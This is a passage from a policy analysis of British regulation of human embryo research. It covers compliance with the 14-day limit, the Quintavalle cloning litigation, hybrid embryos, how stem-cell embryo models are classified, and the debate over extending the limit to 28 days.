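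The pattern of research fits this account. HFEA staff noted that most discoveries had come from the first seven days, and that scientists had not yet fully explored days 7 to 14. Morris wrote in 2017 that researchers had "only begun to explore" the period before the limit. But the most common subjects of British studies, infertility and testing embryos before transfer, concern the first week, so much of the pattern would exist without any rule.

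A shortage of embryos explains much of the rest. In the three years before Niakan's licence renewal, her laboratory thawed 367 embryos and found 118 good enough to use. If it had then lost embryos at the same rate as Li's team, about 28 would have survived an extended culture. At the same two rates, all 675 embryos donated in Britain in 2019 would yield about 50. These figures are rough, because the two teams worked with different embryos and those frozen with newer methods may survive thawing better. Even so, a scientist who needs dozens of healthy embryos for a convincing result has a strong reason to stop at day six.

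Nobody seems to have measured how much the rule itself deters scientists from using the days it allows. Interviewers could ask teams that stop at day seven why they do, but scientists who want a longer limit would have a reason to blame the present one. A better test would be to see what laboratories do when embryos become easier to grow. If survival doubled and they still avoided days 10 to 13, the nearness of the limit would become a more likely cause. In October 2024, one of the HFEA's scientific advisers suggested that it might be premature to reopen the rule while scientists still had so much to learn from the unexplored days within the limit.

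### Why nobody has broken the limit

The useful record of compliance begins in 2016 and covers a small number of laboratories. Criminal law, the difficulty of growing embryos that long, and the expectations of funders, journals and professional bodies could each have kept these laboratories from growing embryos to day 14.

The 2016 studies come close to an experiment on whether the threat of prosecution keeps researchers to the limit. Two teams used the same method at the same time, one under the 1990 Act, with its ten-year prison sentence, and the other in the United States, which has no national law limiting how long a laboratory may keep an embryo. Both stopped before day 14, so the threat of prosecution can't have been what restrained the New York team.

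American rules on funding don't explain the decision either. Since 1996 Congress has attached the Dickey Amendment to an annual spending bill. Kheriaty, an opponent of the research, sets out the amendment's history in a submission, *On Embryo-Destructive Research*. It bars federal money for creating embryos for research, or for research that destroys them, but leaves scientists free to use private or state funds. Because it applies to embryos of any age, it may help explain why few American laboratories do this work, but it gives a privately funded team no reason to stop on day 13 rather than day 16.

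The remaining explanations for why researchers kept to the limit are professional expectations and technical difficulty. The ISSCR's guidelines at the time prohibited research beyond 14 days. The guidelines have no legal force, but universities and funders rely on them, and journals ask for evidence that a committee approved the work. A team that ignored them would have risked its reputation and perhaps its chance to publish, and would have set off a public argument that could have endangered embryo research everywhere. The 14-day rule was also unusually easy to follow because everyone in the field knew the limit.

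In 2021 the ISSCR relaxed its guidelines to allow specialised review of experiments beyond 14 days, provided that local law permits them and the public broadly supports them. If the old guidelines had been the only obstacle, some laboratory in a permissive country might have published work on a 15-day embryo by now. None seems to have done so in five years, which suggests that the difficulty of growing embryos that long plays a part. But this evidence is weak, because the conditions are demanding and few governments have tried to establish what their public supports. Legislators can also be reluctant to extend the limit. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, but the new law still sets a maximum of 14 days, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

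The rule probably stopped the 2016 experiments, and very few teams have probably faced the same choice since because growing embryos for that long is difficult. Professional norms seem to have been enough to keep a prominent academic laboratory that wanted to publish within the limit. The record does not show what British scientists would do if the method became easy and cheap and many laboratories were tempted at once to continue for one more day.

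Better records could show which explanation is right. If embryos mostly fail for biological reasons, the number still alive should fall steadily from day 7 to day 13, with few left by the end. If the limit stops them, laboratories should be ending experiments on many healthy embryos on days 12 and 13. Economists use the same reasoning when they look for declared incomes that bunch just below a tax threshold. British laboratories already have the necessary dates, but their January returns to the HFEA contain only totals. If the returns also gave each embryo's age and condition when its experiment ended, the regulator could see how many embryos reach the limit and which laboratories work close to it.

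## Deciding what counts as an embryo: cloning, hybrids and embryo models

The 14-day limit applies only to what the law recognises as an embryo. As first passed, the 1990 Act defined one as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", which seemed adequate when nobody had made a human embryo without fertilisation. Since then scientists have learned to clone cells, put human DNA into animal eggs and grow stem cells into structures that look much like embryos. Each advance raised the question of whether the Act applied. The courts took two years to settle this for cloned embryos and Parliament took about as long for hybrids, but it remains unsettled for structures grown from stem cells.

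### The ban on cloning that missed its target

To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus from an unfertilised egg, replace it with the nucleus of a body cell, and stimulate the egg to divide. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had produced Dolly the sheep this way.

Parliament tried to outlaw human cloning in 1990 through section 3 of the Act, which stopped the HFEA from licensing anyone to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell. But the scientists who made Dolly had replaced the nucleus of an egg, so the ban did not strictly cover their method, as BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning* pointed out. The Act's definition of an embryo did not obviously cover the result either, since a cloned embryo is made without fertilisation.

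This gap began to matter in January 2001, when Parliament approved regulations that added the study and treatment of serious disease to the permitted purposes of embryo research. Until then, as the journalist Susan Mayor explained in *Human stem cell research gets green light*, scientists could not keep stem cells from embryos growing for long. The HFEA gave the first two licences under the new purposes to a group at Edinburgh University interested in Parkinson's disease and another at King's College London. Some scientists hoped to clone a patient's cells, take stem cells from the resulting embryo and grow tissue that the patient's body would not reject.

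Ministers could add purposes quickly because the 1990 Act let them do so by regulations, which need only a vote in each House. The Act gave them no such power over the definition of an embryo.

### The Quintavalle case

Bruno Quintavalle, the director of the ProLife Alliance, a political party opposed to abortion and embryo research, took the question to the High Court. He argued that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act. The HFEA can license only what the Act covers, so he wanted a ruling that would prevent it from permitting anyone to make cloned embryos.

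| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2001 | Parliament approves the new research purposes, and Quintavalle goes to court |
| 15 November 2001 | The High Court rules that the Act does not cover cloned embryos |
| 4 December 2001 | The Human Reproductive Cloning Act becomes law |
| 18 January 2002 | The Court of Appeal overturns the High Court's ruling |
| 13 March 2003 | The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agrees with the Court of Appeal |

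After winning in the High Court, Quintavalle said the government now had "no power to license or fund any form of cloning", according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. That was true, but the ruling also meant that nobody needed a licence to clone a human embryo. A scientist could apparently have cloned one, kept it for longer than 14 days and transferred it to a woman without breaking the Act.

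The health minister Lord Hunt promised to make reproductive cloning a specific crime, and Parliament did so 19 days after the ruling. The emergency Act made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. Parliament could act this quickly because hardly anyone defended cloning babies. The Act did not cover research, so until the Court of Appeal ruled six weeks later, scientists could still have cloned embryos for experiments without a licence. None seems to have done so, and BioWorld reported that nobody had applied for a licence to derive stem cells from cloned embryos.

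In the Court of Appeal, Lord Phillips said that if Parliament had known of the technique in 1990, it would certainly have included it in the Act. Quintavalle faced an estimated £100,000 in costs and responded that the court had "usurped the functions of Parliament", according to BioNews' *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law*.

The case then went to five judges in the House of Lords. Lord Bingham said that courts should give effect to Parliament's purpose within the permissible bounds of interpretation, as the student guide *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle* records. He thought Parliament had wanted to regulate all live human embryos outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because it assumed embryos would be made that way. Lord Steyn added that judges should generally treat Acts as "always speaking", which means applying them to present conditions unless Parliament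 was dealing with a particular problem of its day.

To show how far a court could go, Lord Bingham said that judges could not apply a law about dogs to cats, but could apply it to an animal that people came to regard as a dog only after Parliament passed the law. On this reasoning, a cloned embryo was an embryo made in a new way.

The judges did not read section 3 as broadly. They held that its ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell did not apply to eggs, so the HFEA could license cloning for research. The ProLife Alliance saw this as inconsistent, because the judges had read the definition broadly, which brought cloning under regulation, and the ban narrowly, which made cloning lawful. BioNews' *Shoddy judgement from law lords* complained that the judges had legalised human cloning without a vote in Parliament.

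The complaint has some force. The judges could reasonably say that Parliament meant the definition to be broad and the ban to stop one known technique. But MPs who voted for that ban in 1990 might well have wanted to stop Dolly's method too, and nobody had asked them. Parliament could also have corrected the definition itself, since it had just passed a cloning law in under three weeks.

The ruling spared Parliament from rewriting the Act for every new method. *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, in BioNews, described it as an important precedent for cases in which science overtakes the law that governs it. But for more than two years, scientists could not be sure whether the HFEA had the power to license their work. The Newcastle group received the first British licence for cloning research in 2004.

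### Embryos that are part human and part animal

Cloning uses a lot of eggs, and women who donate them need hormone treatment and a minor operation. The Newcastle and London teams that applied to make hybrid embryos in late 2006 wanted to use animal eggs instead, mainly from cows. They planned to replace the egg's nucleus with one from a human cell. More than 99 per cent of the DNA would then be human, and the rest would come from the cow's mitochondria, the small structures that supply a cell with energy. The scientists wanted the embryos only as a source of stem cells.

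The House of Lords had decided that an embryo did not need to come from fertilisation, but it had not decided how human an embryo had to be. The HFEA could license these hybrids only if they were "live human embryos". If they were not, no licence was required. The government had proposed banning the hybrids, with possible exceptions, in its plans for a new Act.

The HFEA could not wait for Parliament. The Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology had noted in its *Fifth Report* that once the HFEA accepts that an application is within its remit, the Licence Committee must consider it. The HFEA concluded that the hybrids were probably within its remit. After its public consultation, it agreed in principle in September 2007 that it could license them, and it issued the two licences in January 2008.

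MPs did not vote on the issue until May 2008, when they rejected a ban by 336 votes to 176. The HFEA had approved the experiments before Parliament decided whether they should be legal, which is roughly what Enoch Powell had feared in 1985. In its defence, the HFEA was applying the law as it stood, had consulted widely, and had limited both licences to a year. If Parliament had voted for a ban, the projects would have stopped soon afterwards.

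The 2008 Act received royal assent that November, and its main provisions on embryos took effect in October 2009. It created a new legal category, the "human admixed embryo", which includes:

- an embryo made by putting a human nucleus into an animal egg
- an embryo made from a human egg and animal sperm, or the reverse
- a human embryo to which someone has added animal DNA
- a human embryo to which someone has added animal cells
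- any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA, provided the animal DNA does not predominate

Researchers need an HFEA licence to work with any of these. They must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, and nobody may place such an embryo in a woman or an animal. The last item on the list is meant to cover unforeseen mixtures. It requires a judgement about which species predominates, which could be hard when an embryo contains many cells of each.

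Parliament also removed fertilisation from the main definition. An embryo now means "a live human embryo", including an egg undergoing any process capable of resulting in one. This wrote the result of the Quintavalle case into the Act, but the definition is circular because it does not explain what makes something an embryo. Parliament let ministers extend the definition by regulations in the light of scientific developments. It also repealed the 2001 cloning Act and replaced it with a broader rule that only embryos made from ordinary eggs and sperm may be placed in a woman, with later exceptions for mitochondrial donation.

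The hybrid experiments produced little. In November 2007, while the HFEA was still considering the applications, scientists in Japan and the United States announced that they had turned human skin cells back into stem cells that can form any tissue. Researchers could now make stem cells matched to a patient without using human or animal eggs. They later made some embryo models from the same kind of cell, which again raised the question of what counts as an embryo.

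### What embryo models reproduce

An embryo model begins with stem cells that can turn into many types of tissue. If researchers put the right numbers together and supply the right chemical signals, the cells sort themselves into a structure resembling an embryo at a particular stage. The main types copy different stages:

| Model | Stage it imitates | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blastoid | The blastocyst, at days 5 to 7 | Enough of the cells that help form the yolk sac |
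| The most complete models of 2023 | Roughly days 9 to 14 | Reliability, and accuracy in some tissues |
| Gastruloid | Days 14 to 21 | The tissues that form the placenta and yolk sac |

Two groups published the best-known models in 2023. Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used stem cells it had not genetically altered. It treated some so they would form supporting tissues and mixed these with untreated cells. The best resulting clusters resembled an embryo at day 13 or 14, with a two-layered disc, the beginnings of an amniotic sac, a yolk sac and an outer layer of the kind that forms the placenta.

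Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's group in Cambridge, whose culture method had brought real embryos close to the 14-day limit, engineered some stem cells to switch on genes that turn them into supporting tissue. It then combined these with ordinary stem cells. The resulting models copied several features of an embryo after implantation, and formed cells resembling those of the amnion and the precursors of eggs and sperm. They were less complete than the Weizmann models, and neither group's models had a beating heart or the beginnings of a brain.

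Only a few clusters in every hundred developed properly in the Weizmann experiments, whereas a Chinese team in 2020 kept nearly a quarter of its real embryos alive in extended culture. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by more than 40 specialists, reports that the most complete human models still appear "at low frequencies and with variable morphology". *Raising the bar for human post-implantation embryo models* (2025) describes two newer methods that are more accurate and efficient. A low success rate is also less of an obstacle with models than with embryos, because a laboratory can grow as many stem cells as it wants.

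Blastoids are much easier to make, but how closely they resemble embryos depends on the method. In December 2026 a University of Sydney team compared blastoids made by four widely used methods with real embryos, according to Cadena 3's *Modelos de embriones humanos cultivados en laboratorio presentan sorpresas en su desarrollo*. The team mapped the gene activity of more than 14,000 individual cells from human embryos, then checked whether each blastoid's cells matched the map and changed at the right time. Some methods produced all three types of cell found in a blastocyst. Others produced certain types poorly, or produced many cells that matched no known stage of development. None reproduced a blastocyst perfectly, although blastoids can look convincing under a microscope.

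Models can also grow past the stage at which they start. A team at Washington University in St Louis grew blastoids in a thick gel that imitates the lining of the uterus (Theunissen Lab, *3D-cultured blastoids model human embryogenesis from pre-implantation to early gastrulation stages*, 2023). Researchers have taken mouse embryo models much further, growing some with beating hearts and rudimentary brains, though these were defective. Martinez Arias and colleagues report that nobody has produced comparable human structures.

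### Why the Act seems not to cover them

Most lawyers and scientists assume that today's embryo models are not "live human embryos". They do not come from an egg, and there is no sign that any could develop into a baby. In papers for its members in November 2024, the HFEA listed embryo models among the developments that "currently fall outside regulation". No court has considered the question.

The Quintavalle ruling could support arguments for or against treating embryo models as embryos. The judges decided that the way an embryo is made does not matter, which removes the easiest reason for excluding models. But they also accepted that a cloned embryo is an embryo, whereas a blastoid may only look like one. Lord Bingham reasoned that a law about dogs could cover animals later recognised as dogs, but not cats. The question is therefore whether an embryo model is a kind of embryo or something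 else. The answer could change as models improve, and a laboratory might not know that its work had come to require a licence.

If models are not embryos, the Act's ban on placing the wrong kind of embryo in a woman may not cover them. Doctors who tried to place a model in a woman's uterus would face professional discipline and other laws, and at present the attempt would almost certainly fail. But Martinez Arias and colleagues want governments to prohibit this explicitly, along with attempts to grow a model into a baby in an artificial womb.

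Ministers could use their 2008 power to add embryo models to the definition of an embryo. The whole licensing regime would then apply, but the 14-day rule would fit them badly. The count starts when someone begins to create the embryo, yet a blastoid reaches the stage of a day-six embryo within days, and a gastruloid starts at roughly the stage when research on a real embryo must stop. On the day count alone, a model that started at the day-six stage and kept pace with a real embryo would be at the day-19 stage on its last lawful day. The ban on continuing after the primitive streak appears would end the experiment sooner, if researchers could see the streak. That ban might also forbid many gastruloid experiments almost as soon as they began, because gastruloids form something similar to a streak.

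The HFEA first looked at embryo models as an emerging topic in 2021. By 2024 it was considering how they might be regulated, and it wanted Parliament to "future proof" the Act so that the law would not have to change for each new development. It accepted that a regulator with wider powers should report to Parliament, to avoid appearing to write its own rules. Parliament has not yet acted, and the gap in the law has already lasted longer than those for cloning or hybrids. One reason may be that no court ruling has created an emergency like that of November 2001.

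### The voluntary code and the international guidelines

Scientists and a charity have tried to fill the gap in the meantime. In July 2024 the Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published a code of practice for embryo models. Under the code, an oversight committee reviews each project and examines more complex models more closely. The committee has no legal power, much like the Voluntary Licensing Authority of the 1980s. It can refuse to approve a project, but it relies on universities, funders and journals to enforce the refusal, so it has little influence over a company that does not need to publish.

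The Nuffield Council on Bioethics welcomed the code in its report on embryo models later that year. BioNews' *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* explains that the Council identified two "red lines", against developing models for reproduction and against developing models capable of pain or awareness. Like the code, the Council favoured judging each project separately, but it also proposed a final limit at the stage a real embryo reaches at 56 days.

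The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) has changed how it classifies embryo models. Its 2021 guidelines divided them into "integrated" models, which include the supporting tissues as well as the embryo proper, and "non-integrated" models, which do not. Making integrated models, such as blastoids, required specialised review similar to that for real embryos. Non-integrated models such as gastruloids needed much less scrutiny because, without a placenta or yolk sac, they seemed unable to develop far.

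Then researchers found that some non-integrated models could form advanced structures without supporting tissues. In 2025 the ISSCR dropped the distinction between integrated and non-integrated models and asked for review of all but the simplest models, with closer review for more complex ones. It repeated its ban on placing a model in a uterus and also banned trying to grow one to viability.

Some ethicists regret the change. BioNews' *Complexity without ethics why integration matters for embryo models* argues that the old categories tracked whether a model could reach a stage where it might be sentient or able to survive. It says that if scientists had put some models in the wrong category, they should have moved them, just as zoologists reclassified whales as mammals without abolishing the distinction between mammals and fish. It also argues that complexity has no moral importance in itself.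 One committee might approve a gastruloid because it could never feel anything, while another might block an almost identical project because it looked complicated.

This is a good criticism of "complexity" as a standard. It is a weaker argument for keeping the old categories, because a committee would still need to know what a model could become before classifying it, and experiments are often done to find that out.

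National rules differ widely:

| Country | Treatment of embryo models | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Blastoids count as embryos in law | 14 days |
| France | Separate rules for integrated models | The stage of a 28-day embryo |
| Japan | Guidelines treat present models as distinct from embryos | Ban on reproductive use |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary code | Decided project by project |

Japan's guidelines date from 2026 and allow for revision if the science changes (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026, *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight*). The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the government, has proposed treating some embryo models as embryos and allowing both these models and embryos to develop for up to 28 days.

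### Origin, resemblance and potential

Three obvious tests for what the law should protect as an embryo are how it was made, how closely it resembles an embryo, and what it could become. These tests give the same result for a healthy embryo left over from IVF, but different results in other cases.

| | Made by fertilisation? | Resembles an embryo? | Could become a baby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy IVF embryo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
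| IVF embryo with a fatal chromosome fault | Yes | Largely | No |
| Cloned embryo | No | Yes | Perhaps, since scientists have cloned monkeys |
| Human nucleus in a cow's egg | No | At first | Almost certainly not |
| Blastoid | No | Closely, with the best methods | Not at present |
| Gastruloid | No | In part | No |

Origin is the easiest test to apply, because a laboratory can prove from its records whether it started with an egg and sperm. That made fertilisation an attractive definition in 1990. But cloning showed that an embryo can be made without fertilisation, and some researchers hope to make one from stem cells. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* notes that their goal is a model indistinguishable from an embryo made by fertilisation. Under a test of origin, a laboratory could use such a model without restriction but would need a licence to work on the embryo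 it matches.

An embryo's protection in British law does not depend on having intended parents. The 1990 Act protects an embryo that researchers create from donated eggs and sperm for an experiment as fully as one created for a couple. Some people think that origin matters morally, and Martinez Arias and colleagues point out that embryo models have no intended parents and that nobody makes them to start a pregnancy, but both points are also true of embryos created for research.

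A test based on resemblance would treat like cases alike. *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (BMJ, 2026) argues that embryo models avoid the moral problem only if they lack the features that matter morally, and that models with those features have the same moral status as embryos. The essay accepts that the law might still regulate the two differently. Its argument creates a difficulty for scientists who promote models as an ethical alternative to embryos, because models are more useful to them the more they behave like embryos.

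In *On the moral (in)equivalence of human embryos and stem cell-derived embryo models* (2025), Nienke de Graeff and a colleague dispute the claim that embryo models are morally equivalent to embryos. They were replying to ethicists who had found no intrinsic difference between the two.

Resemblance is hard to use as a test because it comes in degrees. The Sydney team needed data from thousands of cells to compare four kinds of blastoid, and the resulting ranking has no point at which a blastoid becomes an embryo. Two batches made by the same method can also differ. Nobody could confidently make the comparison for the third and fourth weeks, because scientists have so few real embryos of that age. A strict test would also exclude many real embryos, since those that clinics donate are often abnormal.

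People outside science may also look for different features. BioNews' *Public perspectives on stem cell based human embryo models* describes members of the public who thought a model deserved moral consideration because it had a beating heart, regardless of what else it resembled. A gastruloid might have a beating heart but lack most of an embryo's other parts, while a blastoid, which is much closer to a complete embryo, would not have one.

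Potential was what moved the three dissenters on the Warnock Committee, who wanted to ban all embryo research. A test based on it would explain why a clump of skin cells deserves no protection and a cloned embryo might. But nobody can check a human embryo model's potential directly without trying to start a pregnancy with it, which almost everyone wants to forbid. Animal experiments offer some evidence, though human blastoids might do better or worse. Martinez Arias and colleagues report that blastoids made from mouse and monkey cells go through the early steps of implantation in animals but have not yet implanted successfully.

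Potential also depends on what people are prepared to do. An embryo in a dish will not become a baby unless a doctor transfers it, and an ordinary stem cell might contribute to an embryo if scientists gave it enough help. A definition of potential that includes everything technology could make possible covers nearly every stem cell in the laboratory, while one that includes only what something will do when left alone leaves out every embryo outside the body. Limiting potential to what a normal uterus would allow excludes real embryos with fatal faults, though it seems a sensible compromise. Only about a third of fertilised eggs develop beyond the third week, and regulators could not tell in advance which ones they should protect.

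Scientists could also deliberately remove a model's potential, for instance by adding a genetic "kill switch" that stops its growth. A test based only on whether a model could become a baby would miss one that could never be born but could grow a working nervous system.

### Judging several features together

Because each test fails in different cases, *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2026) suggests that committees consider several features of a model together: its stage of development, how many organ systems it combines, whether it could reach the fetal stage and whether it could form working nerve circuits. It suggests that they also consider features that worry the public, such as a beating heart, hands or the beginnings of a face, although these would not by themselves make an experiment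 unacceptable. Naomi Moris, who leads a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute, and most of her co-authors are stem cell scientists or embryologists, so they have an interest in rules that let the work continue.

Their version of potential avoids a common loophole by having a committee consider what the scientists plan to do as well as the model itself. If a model lacked a placenta but the team intended to supply an artificial substitute, the committee would regulate the project as strictly as if the model had its own. Moris and colleagues are also wary of kill switches and of growing advanced models in anaesthetic, because it is unclear what status a model has when scientists have merely suppressed its abilities.

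They recommend precaution on nerve circuits because scientists disagree about when a fetus can feel pain. Many say 22 to 24 weeks, when nerves connect the body to the cortex, while others think pain is possible from 12 to 18 weeks. Sensitivity to touch begins at around eight weeks. Human models have not come close to any of these stages, so the precaution would affect future work more than present experiments.

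The framework's weakness is that it gives committees questions to ask but few answers. The features it lists are not cut-offs, and Moris and colleagues do not explain how much of one feature would outweigh the absence of another. Two committees could still reach opposite decisions about the same gastruloid, which was also the objection to judging models by their complexity.

The most practical part of the proposal is a limit for each project. Researchers would state in advance which stretch of development they want to study and the point at which they will stop, such as the appearance of a particular type of cell. They would also explain how, and how often, they will check for it. They would need a new review to go further. An inspector could compare the laboratory's records with its stated plan, as the HFEA does with a research licence. But limits would differ between projects, so the public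 could not remember them or easily tell whether scientists were keeping to them.

*A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (*Cell*, 2026) proposes two levels of oversight based on one fixed limit. This would be easier to explain to the public, but inspectors would still have to judge what stage a model had reached, because a model has no fertilisation date to count from.

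## Deciding whether to move the limit

Only Parliament can change the 14-day limit, and until 2016 there was little reason to ask it to, because no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive that long. Since then a growing number of scientists and ethicists, joined by the HFEA, have argued for a longer limit, usually 28 days, but they have yet to persuade a legislature. In November 2026 the Dutch parliament relaxed its law on embryo research but kept the 14-day limit, and British ministers have said they cannot reform the 1990 Act in the present session.

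### The choices open to Parliament

| Option | Main argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 14 days | Everyone knows the rule, and scientists still have much to learn within it | Nobody can watch a living human embryo lay out its body |
| Extend the limit to 28 days | Researchers could study the beginnings of the main organs, long before an embryo could feel anything | Scientists could make the same arguments again at day 28 |
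| Choose another marker | The limit would follow something people care about, such as a heartbeat | Embryos in a dish develop unevenly, so people would dispute when the marker had appeared |
| Approve longer experiments case by case | Only the strongest projects would go past 14 days | A regulator would take a moral decision that MPs kept for themselves |
| Drop the limit | The HFEA already demands a good reason for using embryos | The public would lose the promise that helped make the research acceptable |

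A limit based on a different marker need not be later than day 28. A 21-day limit, for example, would let researchers study gastrulation but stop them just before the heart starts to beat. It would also prevent them from studying how the neural tube closes, the stage at which spina bifida begins.

The ISSCR, the international stem cell society, chose the case-by-case approach when it dropped its ban in 2021 and set no new end point. The society cannot change any country's law, so British laboratories must still stop at 14 days.

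In Britain, a 28-day limit and case-by-case approval would differ less than they seem, because the HFEA already judges every project separately and would still decide who could go past day 14 if Parliament moved the limit to 28. The important difference is whether Parliament sets a final limit that the regulator cannot relax. Without one, a scientist who had reached day 28 could apply to continue to day 35, and a committee would need a reason to refuse.

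Parliament passed the 14-day rule in 1990, when nobody could culture a human embryo for that long, and MPs may have found it easier to agree on a limit that did not yet restrict what scientists could do. That precedent weakens the argument against having any limit on the grounds that nobody needs a law against something nobody can do.

Parliament could not extend the limit just by changing 14 to 28 in section 3 of the Act. The same section mentions the primitive streak, so MPs would have to remove that reference or replace it with a later event. They would also have to decide whether to extend the limit for embryos that mix human and animal material, which currently have the same limit.

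The embryo in the earlier example was frozen on 7 March 2026 and thawed six months later, and the last lawful day was 15 September. A 28-day limit counted in the same way would move that to 29 September, which embryologists would call day 27. The neural tube finishes closing at about day 28, so a team studying the last step of closure might have to stop a day too early. Scientists have a similar problem under the current limit, because they have to stop just before the streak usually appears.

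### What scientists hope to learn

In the third week, cells on the surface of the embryo's flat disc move down through the primitive streak and spread out beneath the surface, forming three layers. The top layer makes the skin and nervous system, the middle makes muscle, bone, blood and the heart, and the bottom makes the lining of the gut and lungs. In the fourth week the disc curls into a rough cylinder, the heart starts to beat, and two ridges along the back meet and fuse into the neural tube. If the lower end of the tube stays open, the child has spina bifida, in which the spine does not form properly around the spinal cord. If the upper end stays open, much of the brain does not develop and the baby cannot survive.

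A preserved embryo shows only one moment in one pregnancy. With living embryos, scientists could film cells as they move, or disable a gene and see what goes wrong, as teams in London and Cambridge have done with genes that matter in the first week. A gene that matters only when the neural tube closes would have no visible effect by day 13, so nobody in Britain can study it this way in a real embryo.

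Research after 14 days could help with early pregnancy loss and congenital disorders, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics told the House of Lords in a 2026 briefing. Many embryos die in these two weeks, often before the woman knows that she is pregnant, and doctors can rarely say why. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* quotes Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, as saying that research after 14 days would lead to "different insights" from earlier work.

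### Why supporters chose 28

A 28-day limit would have a biological marker, as the 14-day limit does. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, an extract from an article on how to move to the longer limit, proposes the closing of the neural tube as a visible cut-off. The tube is much larger than the primitive streak, so researchers might be able to see it close without killing the embryo. The article adds that scientists could study development before neurons and sensation arise.

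The point about sensation is sound, since even cautious estimates of when a fetus can feel pain are many weeks after day 28. The point about neurons is weaker, because the first neurons form at around the time the neural tube closes. Some of those who worried about pain in 1984 wanted research to stop when the tube starts to close, and a 28-day limit would also allow research past that stage.

Another reason to stop at 28 days is that scientists can get later tissue more easily from pregnancies. They rarely obtain embryos from the third and fourth weeks, because a woman's period is only about two weeks late when the embryo is 28 days old, and few women have a termination before then. The easier supply after that point weakens the case for growing older embryos in a dish. This argument fits the existing law well, because the HFEA must already be satisfied that a project cannot do without embryos.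 But tissue from a termination cannot show development in progress. A scientist who wanted to film the heart in the fifth week could raise that objection, just as scientists now do about preserved embryos from the third week.

Other arguments rely on the passage of time. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* describes a British bioethicist's argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that technology and knowledge have advanced in the 40 years since the Warnock report. These advances explain why people are asking for a change, but the ability to grow embryos for longer is not in itself a reason to do it. Supporters of a longer limit also don't necessarily think the present one was a mistake. Appleby and Bredenoord, who asked in 2018 whether 14 days should become 28, called the rule "a shining example" of how to make science policy.

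### The embryo's moral status

People who believe an embryo has the status of a child from fertilisation oppose research on embryos of any age. Kheriaty, for instance, describes taking stem cells from an embryo as causing the death of a living human being. On this view, destroying an embryo on day 28 is no worse than destroying it on day 5. They still have a reason to oppose a longer limit, because it would give laboratories a new use for embryos and might increase the number they destroy.

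An extension is a harder question for people who think an embryo's claims grow as it develops, a view close to the one behind the 1984 compromise. A 28-day embryo is only a few millimetres long, but it has a head end, a beating heart and the first signs of arms. Some members of the public have said a beating heart matters to them even in an embryo model. The Warnock Committee's reasoning about twins also no longer supports research after day 14, because a 20-day embryo is one particular individual.

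Supporters of a later limit can reply that individuality matters little in something that cannot think or feel, and that clinics would discard most of these embryos anyway. The second reply is incomplete, because the experiment changes what is lost as well as when it is lost. A surplus embryo that a clinic discards dies at about day 5 as a small ball of cells, while one that a laboratory grows to day 28 dies after its heart has begun to beat.

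The reply about feeling would justify research for several weeks beyond 28 days, since on that view an embryo deserves protection only when it might feel something. Anyone who defends 28 days on this ground needs another reason to stop there, such as caution, the supply of later tissue or the public's unease about older embryos.

### Weak evidence of benefit

Nobody knows whether a human embryo would develop normally in a dish after day 14, so if researchers saw a neural tube fail to close, they would first have to rule out the dish as the cause.

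They would also have very few embryos to work with. A year's British donations might yield about 50 embryos near the present limit. If one in ten of those lasted to day 28, which is only a guess, the whole country would have five a year. That would hardly be enough for one gene-editing study, which needs both edited embryos and unedited ones for comparison.

The history of spina bifida also gives some reason for doubt. The greatest advance in preventing it came from a Medical Research Council clinical trial that gave vitamins to women who had already had an affected pregnancy. In 1991 the Council reported that folic acid prevented about seven in ten of the expected cases. This discovery did not require observing living embryos. But folic acid does not prevent every case, and scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Embryo research might help to explain this.

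Supporters of a longer limit say that banning the experiments prevents anyone from proving them useful. That is true in Britain, but a privately funded laboratory in the United States could lawfully try them, and better results with monkeys would help to show what is possible. Supporters can also point out that the HFEA would still refuse a project that had no good use for the extra days.

The most practical argument for a longer limit is about timing. A new Act could take years, so if MPs waited until the method worked, scientists would be unable to use it until the law changed. The Nuffield Council has warned that delay in updating the Act as a whole could lead to missed opportunities and hurried decisions. But if MPs acted now, they would be permitting experiments before anyone knew how well the method works. The present evidence makes a reasonable case for debating a longer limit, but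 it does not make the change urgent.

### Whether something else would do

Opponents argue that scientists could learn what they need without older embryos. Kheriaty and the law professor Carter Snead want American public money to go to stem cell research that they consider ethically acceptable and that has led to effective treatments. Their argument is about therapy, which can use any type of cell that works. It is much weaker when the purpose is to learn how an embryo develops.

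Embryo models are better substitutes, especially gastruloids, which imitate the third week. But scientists need to compare a model with real embryos to check its accuracy, as the Sydney team did with blastoids, and they have very few embryos from the third and fourth weeks.

This is a good argument for studying some older embryos, but it doesn't justify a general extension. A few laboratories could measure a small number of embryos and share the results so that others could work with models. A case-by-case system would suit that purpose at least as well as a 28-day limit for everyone. Embryos grown without a uterus might also be poor standards for judging models, so scientists would have to compare those embryos with the few preserved specimens from pregnancies.

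### Whether a limit that moves is a limit

Scientists began to ask for a longer limit soon after they came close to the present one. Critics can reasonably say that the 14-day rule never constrained research, because laboratories could not keep embryos alive that long. If Parliament extends the limit now, these critics have little reason to trust a promise to stop at 28 days. Warnock defended a fixed number because she thought it could not be gradually extended.

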